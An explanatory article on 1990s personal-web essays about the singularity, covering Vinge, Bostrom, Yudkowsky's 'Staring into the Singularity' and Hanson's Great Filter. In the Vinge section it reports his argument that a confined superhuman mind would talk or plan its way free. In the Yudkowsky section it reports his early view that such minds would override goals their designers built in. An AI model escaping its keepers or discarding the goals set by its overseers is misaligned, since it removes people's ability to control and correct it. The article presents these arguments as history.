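# Personal websites and self-published web essays on the technological singularity

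## Why 1990s writing on superintelligence appeared on personal web pages

In the second half of the 1990s, a few writers published long essays about machines more intelligent than people on their own web pages. Some of these essays later appeared in journals or books. The best-known writers are the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who listed no institutional affiliation. Self-published web essays reach readers without going through an editor, referee or publisher. A home page preprint is a self-published web essay in the form of a scholarly paper, which its author posts before journal publication or instead of it.

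### The singularity and superintelligence

Most of this writing extends or disputes an earlier essay, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a science-fiction writer in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, wrote it for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. Once these entities drove progress, it would speed up, and they would create even more intelligent entities in even less time. Vinge called this event the singularity because it is the point where "our models must be discarded". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word, though apparently for ordinary progress. He credited the idea of runaway improvement to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence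 explosion" in which machines design better machines.

Vinge saw four routes to superintelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The first three routes depend on better hardware, so he also explained how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the largest machines of 1992 might fall ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s without any computer or network waking up.

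Vinge did not expect anyone to keep a superhuman machine locked in. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them advice that set it free. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less able than its rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours does from a dog's. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

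Superintelligence is a kind of mind, whereas the singularity is an event. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In August 1998, he posted *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a set of answers for newcomers, to an e-mail list. In it he distinguished between weak and strong superintelligence, closely following Vinge's distinction and reusing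 his example of a dog, and warned that the line between them may not be clear-cut.

### How a person published on the web around 1996

To publish a web page, an author needed a text file and an account on somebody's server. Universities gave such accounts to staff and students, and internet providers sold them to everyone else. The author typed the essay with HTML tags, which mark headings and links for the browser, and copied the file to the server. The page's address contained the names of the server and the account, so it worked for as long as the author kept that account and the host kept that server. To correct the essay, the author copied a new file over the old one, which erased the old text unless the author had saved it elsewhere.

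People treated these pages as works in progress. In *the long awaited webpage*, Techamuanivit (1996) announced a site for a research community at the University of California, San Diego, and said it was "in no way finished". She had tried it in Netscape and the text-only browser Lynx, and asked readers using other browsers to report problems.

Relying on a web host was a practical nuisance. In January 1997 the website of the Extropy Institute, an organisation for people who wanted to overcome human limits through technology, went offline for some days. Its president, Max More, blamed the provider's treatment of its customers, and Wiik (1997), in *Re: Extropians web site?*, noted that the provider's own home page had shrunk to two links. One reader offered to donate and look after a machine but could not afford the bandwidth. Wiik preferred to pay a company because maintaining a large site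 takes a lot of time.

A university account was only slightly more stable. Vinge's essay is on a San Diego State server called edoras, but the footnote in a later book reprint gives an address on another of the university's servers, rohan. In *The Technological Singularity*, the online notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) mentioned that a second copy was also available on rohan "at the moment".

### What a journal supplies

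A journal article has been refereed. Its text stays the same, its author cannot change its date, and its reference (volume, year, page) still works after the author changes jobs. The text that the journal publishes, and that others are expected to cite, is called the version of record.

A page on a personal account has no referees, and its date is whatever the author types at the top. Even an honest author's dates could leave readers unsure what had changed. Bostrom (1997) dated *Predictions from Philosophy?* 9 April 1997 and noted that he had modified it in October 1997 and September 1998. That is more than many pages offered, but he did not mark the changes. In a passage on possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite, he refers to NASA's announcement "a few months before the first version of this paper was written" and then discusses newer analyses that cast doubt on it. Readers can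 tell that he rewrote something here, but not what the April text looked like.

Vinge's essay is an exception among the early texts because it had a version of record from the start. NASA included it in a numbered volume of conference proceedings, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. But the web copies differ. The copy on the roboticist Hans Moravec's university pages, *Technological Singularity* (1993), is a tightened version. In it, the imprisoned mind thinks of a way to escape, rather than of "helpful advice" that happens to free it, as on Vinge's own page, so anyone quoting the passage has to say which copy they used.

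### The physicists' server and Harnad's proposal

By then, physicists had found a more orderly way to circulate unrefereed papers. In 1991, Paul Ginsparg, a theoretical physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, spent a couple of afternoons writing simple software that let colleagues e-mail drafts to a central store and fetch them from it. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, dated the first submission to 14 August 1991. In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), he called the system "an expedient hack", meant to serve one subfield of perhaps a hundred articles a year and to tide readers over for the three months or so until the paper copies arrived.

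Ginsparg's preprint server, later named arXiv, became a permanent archive almost by accident. According to *Automating the Horae* (2016), a history of the server, disk space became cheap enough in the early 1990s to keep the old preprints, and Ginsparg agreed to keep them. A physicist's memoir, *On how the Cyberspace arose to fulfill theoretical physicists' needs* (2017), dates access by file transfer to 1991, through the menu system Gopher to 1992, and through the web to 1993.

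The server handled revisions differently from a home page. According to *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads*, by 2002 authors could revise a paper as often as they liked, but the server numbered every version and nobody could revoke an old one. Its record of public revisions goes back to 1997, when Bostrom was overwriting his own file. The current rules, in *Submission Version Availability*, let a writer cite a particular version by adding its number to the paper's identifier.

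Physicists came to rely on these identifiers. *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing* reports that the most cited article in high-energy physics in 1998 had been an unpublished e-print for about ten months. The server thus gave a paper an independently recorded date, a fixed text and a lasting reference. It left only refereeing to the journals, since its moderators screened out only submissions that were misplaced or plainly unsuitable.

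Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, wanted scholars in every field to put their papers online themselves. He first circulated the idea by e-mail on 27 June 1994, as an abstract for a conference in London. That abstract, *Subversive Proposal* (Harnad, 1994), called for publicly retrievable archives of "esoteric" work, by which he meant writing that has no market and that scholars publish for their peers to read, without expecting to sell it. The book chapter version, *A Subversive Proposal* (Harnad, 1995), covers both refereed and unrefereed papers and argues that once all researchers post both, the literature will be free for all.

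In theory, that describes Bostrom's practice rather well. But in *Re: The 1994 "Subversive Proposal" at 15*, Harnad (2009) called the word "esoteric" a red herring and said that his primary target had been refereed journal articles. He wanted authors to post a free copy of something that a journal had already vetted, or soon would. Much of the singularity writing had no journal version, so the web page was the only copy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not appeal to Harnad or to the physicists when they announced their pages.

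### Why these authors used their own pages

One explanation is that no journal would have suited this writing. The best evidence is *Foundations of Transhumanism* (Bostrom 1997), which on 25 October announced a new website of academic texts on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom said that a student who wanted to write an MA thesis on the subject would struggle to persuade her professors that it was more than science fiction, and that several people had contacted him with that problem. He had particular trouble finding transhumanist texts "of the sort that are publishable in academic journals". Where none existed, he included a short paper of his own as a placeholder.

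Bostrom is complaining about a shortage of papers. He does not say that editors had turned any away, and there were places to send them. His own paper on superintelligence came out in a futures studies journal in 1998. Anders Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, a long list of links, includes both essays on personal pages and an article by Hanson on the economics of the singularity from the June 1998 *Journal of Transhumanism*. The Extropy Institute sold a magazine, *Extropy*, and when its web successor opened in February 1998, More asked for article ideas in *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading*. The field lacked a venue that a professor in an established discipline would have respected. That may well have made personal pages more attractive, but it did not force anyone to use them.

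The lack of an academic post is a weaker explanation, because it applies to Yudkowsky but not to Vinge or Bostrom. Bostrom gave the London School of Economics as his affiliation, yet he put his 1997 site on a commercial provider's server.

The evidence that speed was a reason is much stronger. On the evening of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, announced a text he described as about halfway complete at 210 kilobytes, or very roughly 35,000 words. He released it unfinished because an online discussion of Vinge's singularity had just begun and the finished page might take another two weeks. An hour later, in *SITE: Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a second page, of about 65 kilobytes, with conclusions drawn from the first. The discussion was due to end on 20 September, too soon for a journal to have published either page.

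The same discussion shows that writers wanted comments. Hanson organised it and collected the contributions on a page called *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He wrote there that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic critically, and that he hoped to induce a better one. People could and did argue by e-mail, but it was poorly suited to a text of 35,000 words. Yudkowsky kept the long text on his page, sent the list its address and table of contents, and promised to post highlights in reply to other people's comments.

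Some authors mainly wanted readers. Yudkowsky (1996) announced his first two pages in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, recommending them to "all humans on the planet Earth" without asking for criticism. Bostrom wanted to give "easy access" to good texts. Vinge allowed anyone to copy his essay in full, and the notice on Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* gave similar permission. A free page that anyone could copy was a better way to reach readers than a magazine that cost $13 for three issues.

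### The Extropians list

Link collections such as Sandberg's helped readers find new pages, and Bostrom, in *Re: Foundations of Transhumanism*, told people who wanted an exhaustive bibliography to use the search engine AltaVista. News of new pages spread mainly through the Extropians list, an e-mail discussion list that the Extropy Institute ran. A later retrospective, *a double feature on the extropians*, counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among its prominent members, along with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

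In October 1996 the list's manager posted the full welcome file sent to new subscribers (McFadzean, 1996, *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). In it, McFadzean named artificial intelligence, life extension, nanotechnology and "the economics of accelerating change" among the topics. McFadzean promised high-quality feedback but warned that the list was no place for "debating the basics", and that subscribers would probably refute, and finally ignore, anyone who argued for dying a natural death at sixty. An author who announced an essay there could count on readers who knew the background, but hardly any of them would think the whole subject absurd, so their criticism would be narrower than an outside referee's.

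The list encouraged prefixes in subject lines so that readers could sort the heavy traffic, and Yudkowsky put "SITE:" on his announcements of new pages. That tag seems to have been more his habit than a rule. The welcome file gives PHIL, MATH, SCI and CHAT as examples, and Blanco-Losada (1996), in *META: Using Subject Headers*, found POL, TECH, BOOK/WEB and LAW when he looked through the archive that December. Bostrom announced his site with only its title, and More's *NodeNet: Web page just put up* had no tag either. By June 1999, according to Dancing Heart Rising (1999), in *META: re: Improving the Extropians list*, prefixes had mostly died out because no software had ever enforced them.

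With or without a tag, an announcement gave a page a date that did not depend on the author's word, provided that somebody kept the message. Nobody kept a public archive in the early years. Burch (1998) recalled in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that the list had once been private and open only to paying subscribers. It dropped the fee around 1995. Members of the private list had needed a poster's permission to forward a message, and Freeman (1996) concluded in *History/archive of list* that anything of value said there was "essentially lost". More (1996) confirmed on 3 August, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, that the first five years had no archive and that a public one had started a couple of weeks before. Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" that November, so his message survives with its date and time.

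## Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" (1996)

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced the essay in a message timestamped 23:05 Mountain time on 18 November 1996. The message introduced two pages. "Staring into the Singularity" was meant to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and why it is futile to discuss life after the singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. "Algernon's Law" was a practical guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. Yudkowsky did not mention the argument that opens later copies of "Staring into the Singularity", that computers speed up the research that produces faster computers.

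### The speed argument

In the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Papworth (2005) quotes the essay's opening as it stood that year. Yudkowsky starts from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. He restates it as doubling every two years of work, and then every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. All three versions give the same forecast while the researchers are human, because a person experiences one year per calendar year. The forecasts diverge once AIs as capable as human researchers do the work.

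After two years these AIs have doubled the speed of computers, and they run on the new machines themselves. They now get through two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, then six weeks. The intervals form a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The first *n* intervals add up to 4 − 4/2ⁿ years. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. The researchers still experience two years in each interval, so an endless amount of research fits into four calendar years.

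"Singularity" here means a date at which a quantity becomes infinite, which is not quite what Vinge meant. List member Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, noted that some people on the list used the word to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, and others a horizon beyond which earlier people could not understand what was going on. Yudkowsky argued for both senses.

Because the intervals halve, the total time is always twice the first interval. Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, sent a "quick intro" to someone whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed. He used a doubling time of eighteen months, which put infinite computing power three years after computers match human researchers. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and current computers 10¹², computers need between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years, to become the required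 100,000 times faster. Counting from November 1996, they catch up with the brain in late 2021 and reach infinite computing power three years later, which agrees with his date of "approximately 2025".

In the same message he called these arguments "totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic because bacteria in a dish also grow by doubling, yet do not outweigh the world in four days. He also thought them too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think, presumably meaning that intelligent researchers would find ways to go faster than the curve.

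The four-year sum rests on several assumptions:

- Progress in computing depends on how long researchers spend working as they experience it, and not on the calendar.
- Programmers know how to write an AI that matches a human researcher by the time the hardware matches a brain.
- The AIs move to each new generation of chips at once, and a chip that is twice as fast makes them think twice as fast.
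- Everything else that the research requires, including factories, instruments and experiments, speeds up by the same factor.
- Each doubling takes as much work as the one before, however many there have been, and no physical limit ends the series.

If programmers take longer than expected to write the AIs, the series of doublings starts later but takes less time, because hardware will be faster than the brain by then. On chips twice as fast as a brain, the first doubling takes one year and the whole series takes two. If any of the other assumptions fails, the total time may no longer be finite.

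### Factories and experiments

The assumption about factories and experiments is the easiest to attack. A new chip has to be fabricated and tested, and neither step goes any faster because the designers think faster. Suppose that six months of the first two-year cycle are physical work. The AIs can shrink the other eighteen months to nine, then to four and a half, but the six months stay. The intervals are then 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on. After a little over four years, computers are eight times as fast, whereas in Yudkowsky's series they would already be infinitely fast. The eventual pace, a doubling every six months or so, would still be extraordinary, but it is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity.

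Finney raised two other difficulties on 30 November 1996. First, engineers already used computers to design computers, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described was already part of the existing doubling time. Second, if everyone thinks ten times faster, ten times as much happens in a given period, but nobody who shares in the speed-up sees faster progress than before. This second point means that only someone still thinking at biological speed would experience anything as sudden as the essay describes, but it does not refute the series, which counts calendar years.

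Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A commenter had argued, much as Finney had, that chip design was already recursive. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that the eighteen-month doubling time would change by about a month either way. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, at negligible cost to the company. Neither had figures from Intel, and Yudkowsky said he would accept correction from someone who worked there.

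He then imagined that the engineers themselves are uploads, human minds running as software on the chips they design. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the subjective time that has passed for the engineers. In suitable units, computer speed grows as e^y. That speed is also the rate at which subjective time passes, so

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

for some constant *C*. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity. This is the halving series in continuous form, though it arrives sooner. With a doubling time of two subjective years, the infinity comes after about 2.9 years instead of four, because the engineers benefit from every small improvement at once and do not wait for a full doubling.

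This time Yudkowsky stated his assumptions. He assumed that the whole economy, including the customers and investors, runs on the chips, that robotics supplies sensors and manipulators that keep pace, and that chip technology has not yet hit physical limits. He also showed how to relax these assumptions. If chips would have stagnated for ten years in a world of human engineers, the uploads face ten subjective years of stagnation, or about eight weeks of calendar time at 64 times human speed. If physical work is the limiting factor, a curve for how fast sensors and manipulators improve should replace the curve for chips.

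That is a fair way to write the objection down, but it leaves open how fast factories and instruments would improve, which is what the objection is about. If they don't improve, the feedback has no effect. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that such a process "can bottleneck for a billion years". Hanson complained there that the model was "extremely stark" and lacked the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky had not meant it as a forecast. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and pointed out that known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time. He also thought it avoided the interesting question, since it deals with faster minds, not smarter ones, and a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

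### Minds beyond comprehension

Yudkowsky was already making a separate case about smarter minds in 1996. Part of it survives word for word because he quoted it on 3 December in a list thread titled "Singularity-worship". He wrote that the essay contained a technical definition of smartness, and he copied out its first paragraph. The definition measures a mind by what the mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the ideas it handles as single units, and on the structures it can build from them. A mind comprehends an idea if its primitives can fit together in the right way. To invent the idea, it has to find that arrangement by itself. Yudkowsky compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the one between P and NP in complexity theory, roughly the problems a computer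 can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly.

He then described what he called a Perceptual Transcend, which occurs when the structures of one generation of minds become the primitives of the next. The newer minds find obvious whatever the older ones could invent, and they take in the whole of human knowledge at a glance, as a person takes in a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power. He left open whether such minds would also have qualitatively new kinds of thought. He added that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds.

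His evidence that such a gap would be unbridgeable came largely from his own life. On 2 December Yudkowsky told the thread that he was still discovering things in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* years after he first read it, and that he knew he would never match Hofstadter. He had also been taking Prozac, which he said had switched off his creative abilities. While on it, he spent days on a game of Life simulator that kept crashing. Once his abilities had mostly returned, he removed the bugs and doubled the program's speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. He saw no point in the list's arguments, such as the one about the cost of reviving frozen bodies, because transhuman minds would settle them in seconds.

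These are differences between people, or between one person's good and bad months, but the essay's claim is about minds far outside that range. A list member who signed as Twirlip of Greymist asked how Yudkowsky could know that his model could be extrapolated, since ability might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky answered with his definition of smartness and the Perceptual Transcend. He argued that even if new kinds of thought never appear, a mind could build familiar structures out of much larger primitives, and a human brain would need billions of years to simulate the result. This supports the claim that humans could follow such a mind in principle but never in practice, which is weaker than "utter incomprehensibility" but enough to justify Yudkowsky's advice to stop speculating about it.

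### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky was confident that people should hurry towards the singularity, which is odd if nobody can understand life after it. His reasoning, as he laid it out on 3 December, starts with ordinary goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch that evolution has made unpleasant. Most chains of goals end like this, in something that evolution or upbringing supplied and nobody has justified. The meaning of life, if there is one, would be a goal that justifies itself and holds for every mind. Yudkowsky had not found it, but he expected that smarter minds could, so he thought the sensible goal until then was to create them.

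He used the same reasoning to argue that the new minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical. They would question all their goals, including any their designers had built in, and they would know if human lives had an objective meaning. He therefore opposed building in anything like the Laws of Robotics, which he thought could backfire badly. If human lives had no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

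Yudkowsky's argument requires that a self-justifying goal exist and that a mind that finds it act on it. He supported the first claim with an analogy to the First Cause, and said that some of his other reasons were unpublished. He was more careful about the second claim than his conclusion suggests. He made the ethics of the Powers depend on whether such a goal could override built-in ones, but gave no argument that it could. Finney used the essay's own thesis to object that if people cannot understand life after the singularity, they cannot know that it will be more meaningful.

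In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message to the list, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong and that even ethical Powers might take humanity apart for efficiency. But he said his dedication to the singularity was much the same whether he put the relevant probabilities at 0 or at 90 per cent.

### Algernon's Law

In December 1996 Yudkowsky ranked the enhancement of human intelligence above nanotechnology, faster computers and AI, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI. He set out his plan for enhancement in a companion page, *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, states that "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation made people much cleverer without any drawback, it would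 already have spread. There are several ways around the law. A person may gladly accept lower reproductive success, and designers can combine changes that are harmful singly but compensate for one another, which evolution would take eons to assemble. Yudkowsky's main proposal was to stimulate the brain area behind one emotion continuously, preferably from childhood, so that the mental ability the emotion calls on takes over neurons from other abilities. This would produce a specialist with blind spots. On the list he called this a "practical, proven method", but the page describes a research programme in which the first step after choosing an emotion is to try the method on chimpanzees.

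### What survives of the 1996 text

The list archive preserves the date of the announcement but not the addresses of the two pages. The archive was regenerated in November 2002, and many links are missing from that copy. In the message to the man from *Fortune*, the sentence recommending the essay breaks off after "at". The address appears in Yudkowsky's signature of 3 December 1996, which places both pages in an account with the provider Tezcat. By September 1998 his signature gave an address at Pobox, which had handled his e-mail all along, and the file names now had underscores. A reader with the 1996 address would have had to find the page again.

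A recommendation site lists *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) with the date 27 May 2001 and a link to a copy in a web archive, but it is unclear whether the date is that of the text or of the capture. Numbering essays like software became a habit of Yudkowsky's. The number 1.2.5 implies several earlier versions but does not show what changed between them.

On LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, one reader asked why the "1996 essay" mentioned the Singularity Institute several times when the institute dated from 2000. Another replied that the earliest version he could find was one that Yudkowsky had updated in 2000, adding links to the new organisation's website among other changes. This fits a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), in which Yudkowsky dates the institute's creation to July 2000. He had already proposed an institute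 of that name in the body of the same document, so the essay could have mentioned it slightly before 2000, but the links to its site must date from 2000 or later.

The companion page shows the same mixture more clearly. It is labelled version 1.1, created on 18 November 1996 and updated on 26 February 1999. Some passages must have been added after the page was created, because Yudkowsky answers objections that readers had e-mailed him and refers to "the first version of this page". The law is worded differently in the announcement, where it covers "any simple enhancement of the human mind" and lacks the word "major". He may have narrowed it in response to the objections, or only paraphrased it for the list.

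The messages of late 1996 allow a partial reconstruction of "Staring into the Singularity". The announcement shows that the first version dealt with incomprehensibility and contained the Interim Meaning of Life. The speed argument was on the page by 28 November, when Yudkowsky told his correspondent that the essay expanded on it. The paragraph on smartness was there by 3 December, and the passage on the Perceptual Transcend probably was too. Yudkowsky quoted that passage without naming its source, but Twirlip replied on 9 December that there had been no need to define the term again.

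The wording of the speed argument is less certain. Yudkowsky used eighteen months in his message of 28 November, while the outline that Finney answered two days later has two subjective years, and either figure could have been on the page. In the copy that Papworth quoted in 2005, the numbers for computers and the brain "match in: 2021". The figures from November 1996 give the same year, but the sentence could have been written later. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, they are ten times as fast after five years and have five years less to go, so Yudkowsky would have arrived at 2021 whenever he did the calculation. The original length of the essay, its order and most of its sentences remain unknown.

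## Robin Hanson's "The Great Filter", rewritten in public (1996–1998)

On the morning of 9 August 1996, while the Extropians list was discussing possible life on Mars, Hanson wrote a short paper on what such life would mean for humanity's future. That afternoon, in *Re: Mars life implications*, Hanson (1996) sent the list the paper's title, abstract and web address and asked for comments. Over the following weeks he kept overwriting the page while people argued about it.

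### The argument

In the version of *The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?* now online, Hanson (1998) begins by noting that space near us looks dead. Astronomers can explain planets, stars and galaxies without supposing that anyone has altered them. Yet life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and Hanson expected technological life to do the same in space. A few members of a civilisation could start the expansion even if most preferred to stay at home. He gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to expand at close to the speed of light within a million years. Colonists on that scale would surround stars with solar collectors or take planets apart, and we would notice. So it seems that no civilisation has started such an expansion near enough and early enough for it to have reached us by now.

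Hanson listed nine stages from dead matter to such an expansion: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and the "colonization explosion". Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through the early stages, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last stage. If all these accounts were right, the sky would be full of colonies, so at least one step must be much less probable than it looks. Hanson called the whole obstacle between dead matter and expansion the Great Filter.

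The following example shows how the argument works, using invented probabilities and Hanson's figure for the number of stars, a billion trillion (10²¹).

| Step | All steps fairly easy | Origin of life very hard | Last step very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable planet | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Life begins | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹³ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Complex cells | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
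| Technology | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expansion into space | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| Expected civilisations at our stage | 100 billion | 10 | 100 billion |
| Expected expanding civilisations | 10 billion | 1 | 1 |

An empty sky rules out the first set of figures but fits both of the others. If the origin of life is the hard step, humanity has a one in ten chance of expanding. If the last step is the hard one, the chance is one in a hundred billion. If scientists found life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth, that would mean life begins easily, and the improbability would have to come from some other step, perhaps the one ahead of us. Hanson therefore thought evidence of extraterrestrials would be bad news, though valuable. Radio signals would be worse than microbes, because they would show that the whole path up to our stage is easy.

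If the filter lies ahead of us, extinction is an obvious way it could stop humanity from expanding, but a humanity that survived and permanently banned colonisation would also fail to expand. Hanson recommended taking nuclear war, ecological collapse and dangerous physics experiments especially seriously, even if doing so substantially slowed economic growth. On 21 September 1996 he told the list that if the filter lay ahead, the chance of starting a wave of colonisation was only 1 in 10²⁰. He was more hopeful himself, because he thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

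The argument depends heavily on the claim that civilisations would expand if they could. If interstellar travel is practically impossible, the filter that needs explaining is much smaller, and humanity may survive without leaving home. Some astronomers had proposed that advanced civilisations lose the desire to expand. Hanson answered that nearly all of them would have to lose it, because if even one in a thousand kept it, most of the filter would still be unexplained. Bostrom objected on 22 August that Hanson relied too much on social science. Technology might make some societies far more stable than any in history, and beings who could adjust their own motivations might not behave as social scientists expect. Hanson replied that the more ways people could differ, the more likely it was that somebody would try to expand.

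Bostrom also asked what use the warning would be. If millions of similar civilisations had failed, some had presumably worked out the same argument and taken precautions. Hanson replied that the answer depended on the size of the remaining filter, and that "hard times are no reason to give up".

### Two weeks of changes

The earliest surviving criticism of the text dates from 13 August, when Bostrom quoted a passage on panspermia, the spread of life through space. Hanson had written that if life began in a distant molecular cloud and drifted here, it could have been very unlikely to begin in any one place. Bostrom pointed out that such a cloud would probably have seeded many other planets too, and that life from some of them should have expanded far enough for us to see. Hanson replied less than three hours later that he had thought of this himself at the weekend and had "just revised the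 paper to reflect it".

In *The Great Filter*, posted to two lists on 19 August, John K Clark (1996), a regular contributor, recommended the paper and copied out its stages, of which there were then seven. He suspected that the hard part might be getting an intelligent animal with hands, since dolphins and whales have large brains but no technology. Hanson (1996) rejected this the next day in a reply with the same title, *The Great Filter*, asking why our ancestors took that step so soon after the previous one if it was so improbable. He also apologised to the list for having "continuously and dramatically" changed the page since he announced it. If ten people had read it, he wrote, "you each probably read a substantially different version."

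By 22 August Hanson had given up the objection he had just made to Clark. He posted an excerpt from the current version and said he had made a lot of progress "in the last day". He now argued that how long a step took tells us almost nothing about how hard it was, provided it was hard enough.

Suppose that life has a limited time *W* in which to complete *N* steps in order, and that each step has a constant chance per year of happening once the previous one is complete. Let the expected waiting times *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ all be much longer than *W*. Then the probability density of any particular set of durations is about 1/(*T*₁*T*₂…*T*ₙ), however the steps divide up the available time. So on the rare planets where every step succeeds, all divisions of the time are about equally likely. Each step takes *W*/(*N* + 1) on average, and the same amount of time is left over at the end. The probability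 of finishing at all is about

*W*ᴺ / (*N*! × *T*₁*T*₂…*T*ₙ).

In the copy now online, Hanson illustrates this with five combination locks that a person has one hour to open, in order, by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when all five open in time, the two hardest take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The roughly equal gaps between major changes in the early fossil record are therefore compatible with steps that would normally take far longer than the age of the universe. That copy credits a 1983 paper by the physicist Brandon Carter for part of this reasoning.

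The numbers had changed a good deal since the August excerpt:

| | 22 August 1996 | Text now online |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Four tasks in an hour | Five locks in an hour |
| Steps in the estimate | 7 | 11 |
| Average chance of passing a step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected time for a hard evolutionary step | 1 trillion years | 30 billion years |
| Expected time left for life on Earth | 1 billion years | 0.3 billion years |

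The factors in both sets of steps multiply to a filter of about the right size, 10²¹ in August and 10²² later. On 5 September Hanson explained that he wanted more steps because each could then be less improbable, which was easier to reconcile with what biologists thought. His conversion into years is rough. With nine evolutionary steps and a window of 4.8 billion years, the formula above gives each step an average factor of a hundred only if the expected times are nearer 115 billion years than 30 billion.

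Three hours after Hanson posted the excerpt, Bostrom sent comments on an earlier version that treated the speed of evolution differently. One explanation it gave for that speed was that Earth might have only a short "window of opportunity", perhaps because a runaway greenhouse effect was coming. Bostrom argued that 1.7 billion years, the longest step on record, was not remarkably quick. On 24 August Hanson agreed and added: "My views have changed greatly since that version of the paper." Bostrom had called that version a great improvement on the one he had read a week earlier.

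This is silent revision, a change to a page that leaves no record of what the author changed or when. Hanson told the list about several of the changes, but anyone who came to the page without following the list would have found a finished-looking paper with no sign of its earlier versions. Working this way let him get criticism quickly and act on it within hours, but it also meant that his critics sometimes responded to arguments he had already dropped. He acknowledged the problem on 20 August, when he wrote that he would learn to hold things back longer before announcing them.

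### What the critics changed

Clark prompted the clearest change when he returned to the subject of hands on 22 August with better evidence. "Lucy", the early human ancestor who lived about 3.5 million years ago, walked upright and had a hand suited to precise gripping, but her brain was only about the size of a chimpanzee's, so the hand came before the big brain. Hanson replied the next morning, "Good point. List has been changed accordingly." The stage that had read "Animals with big brains" now reads "Tool-using animals with big brains".

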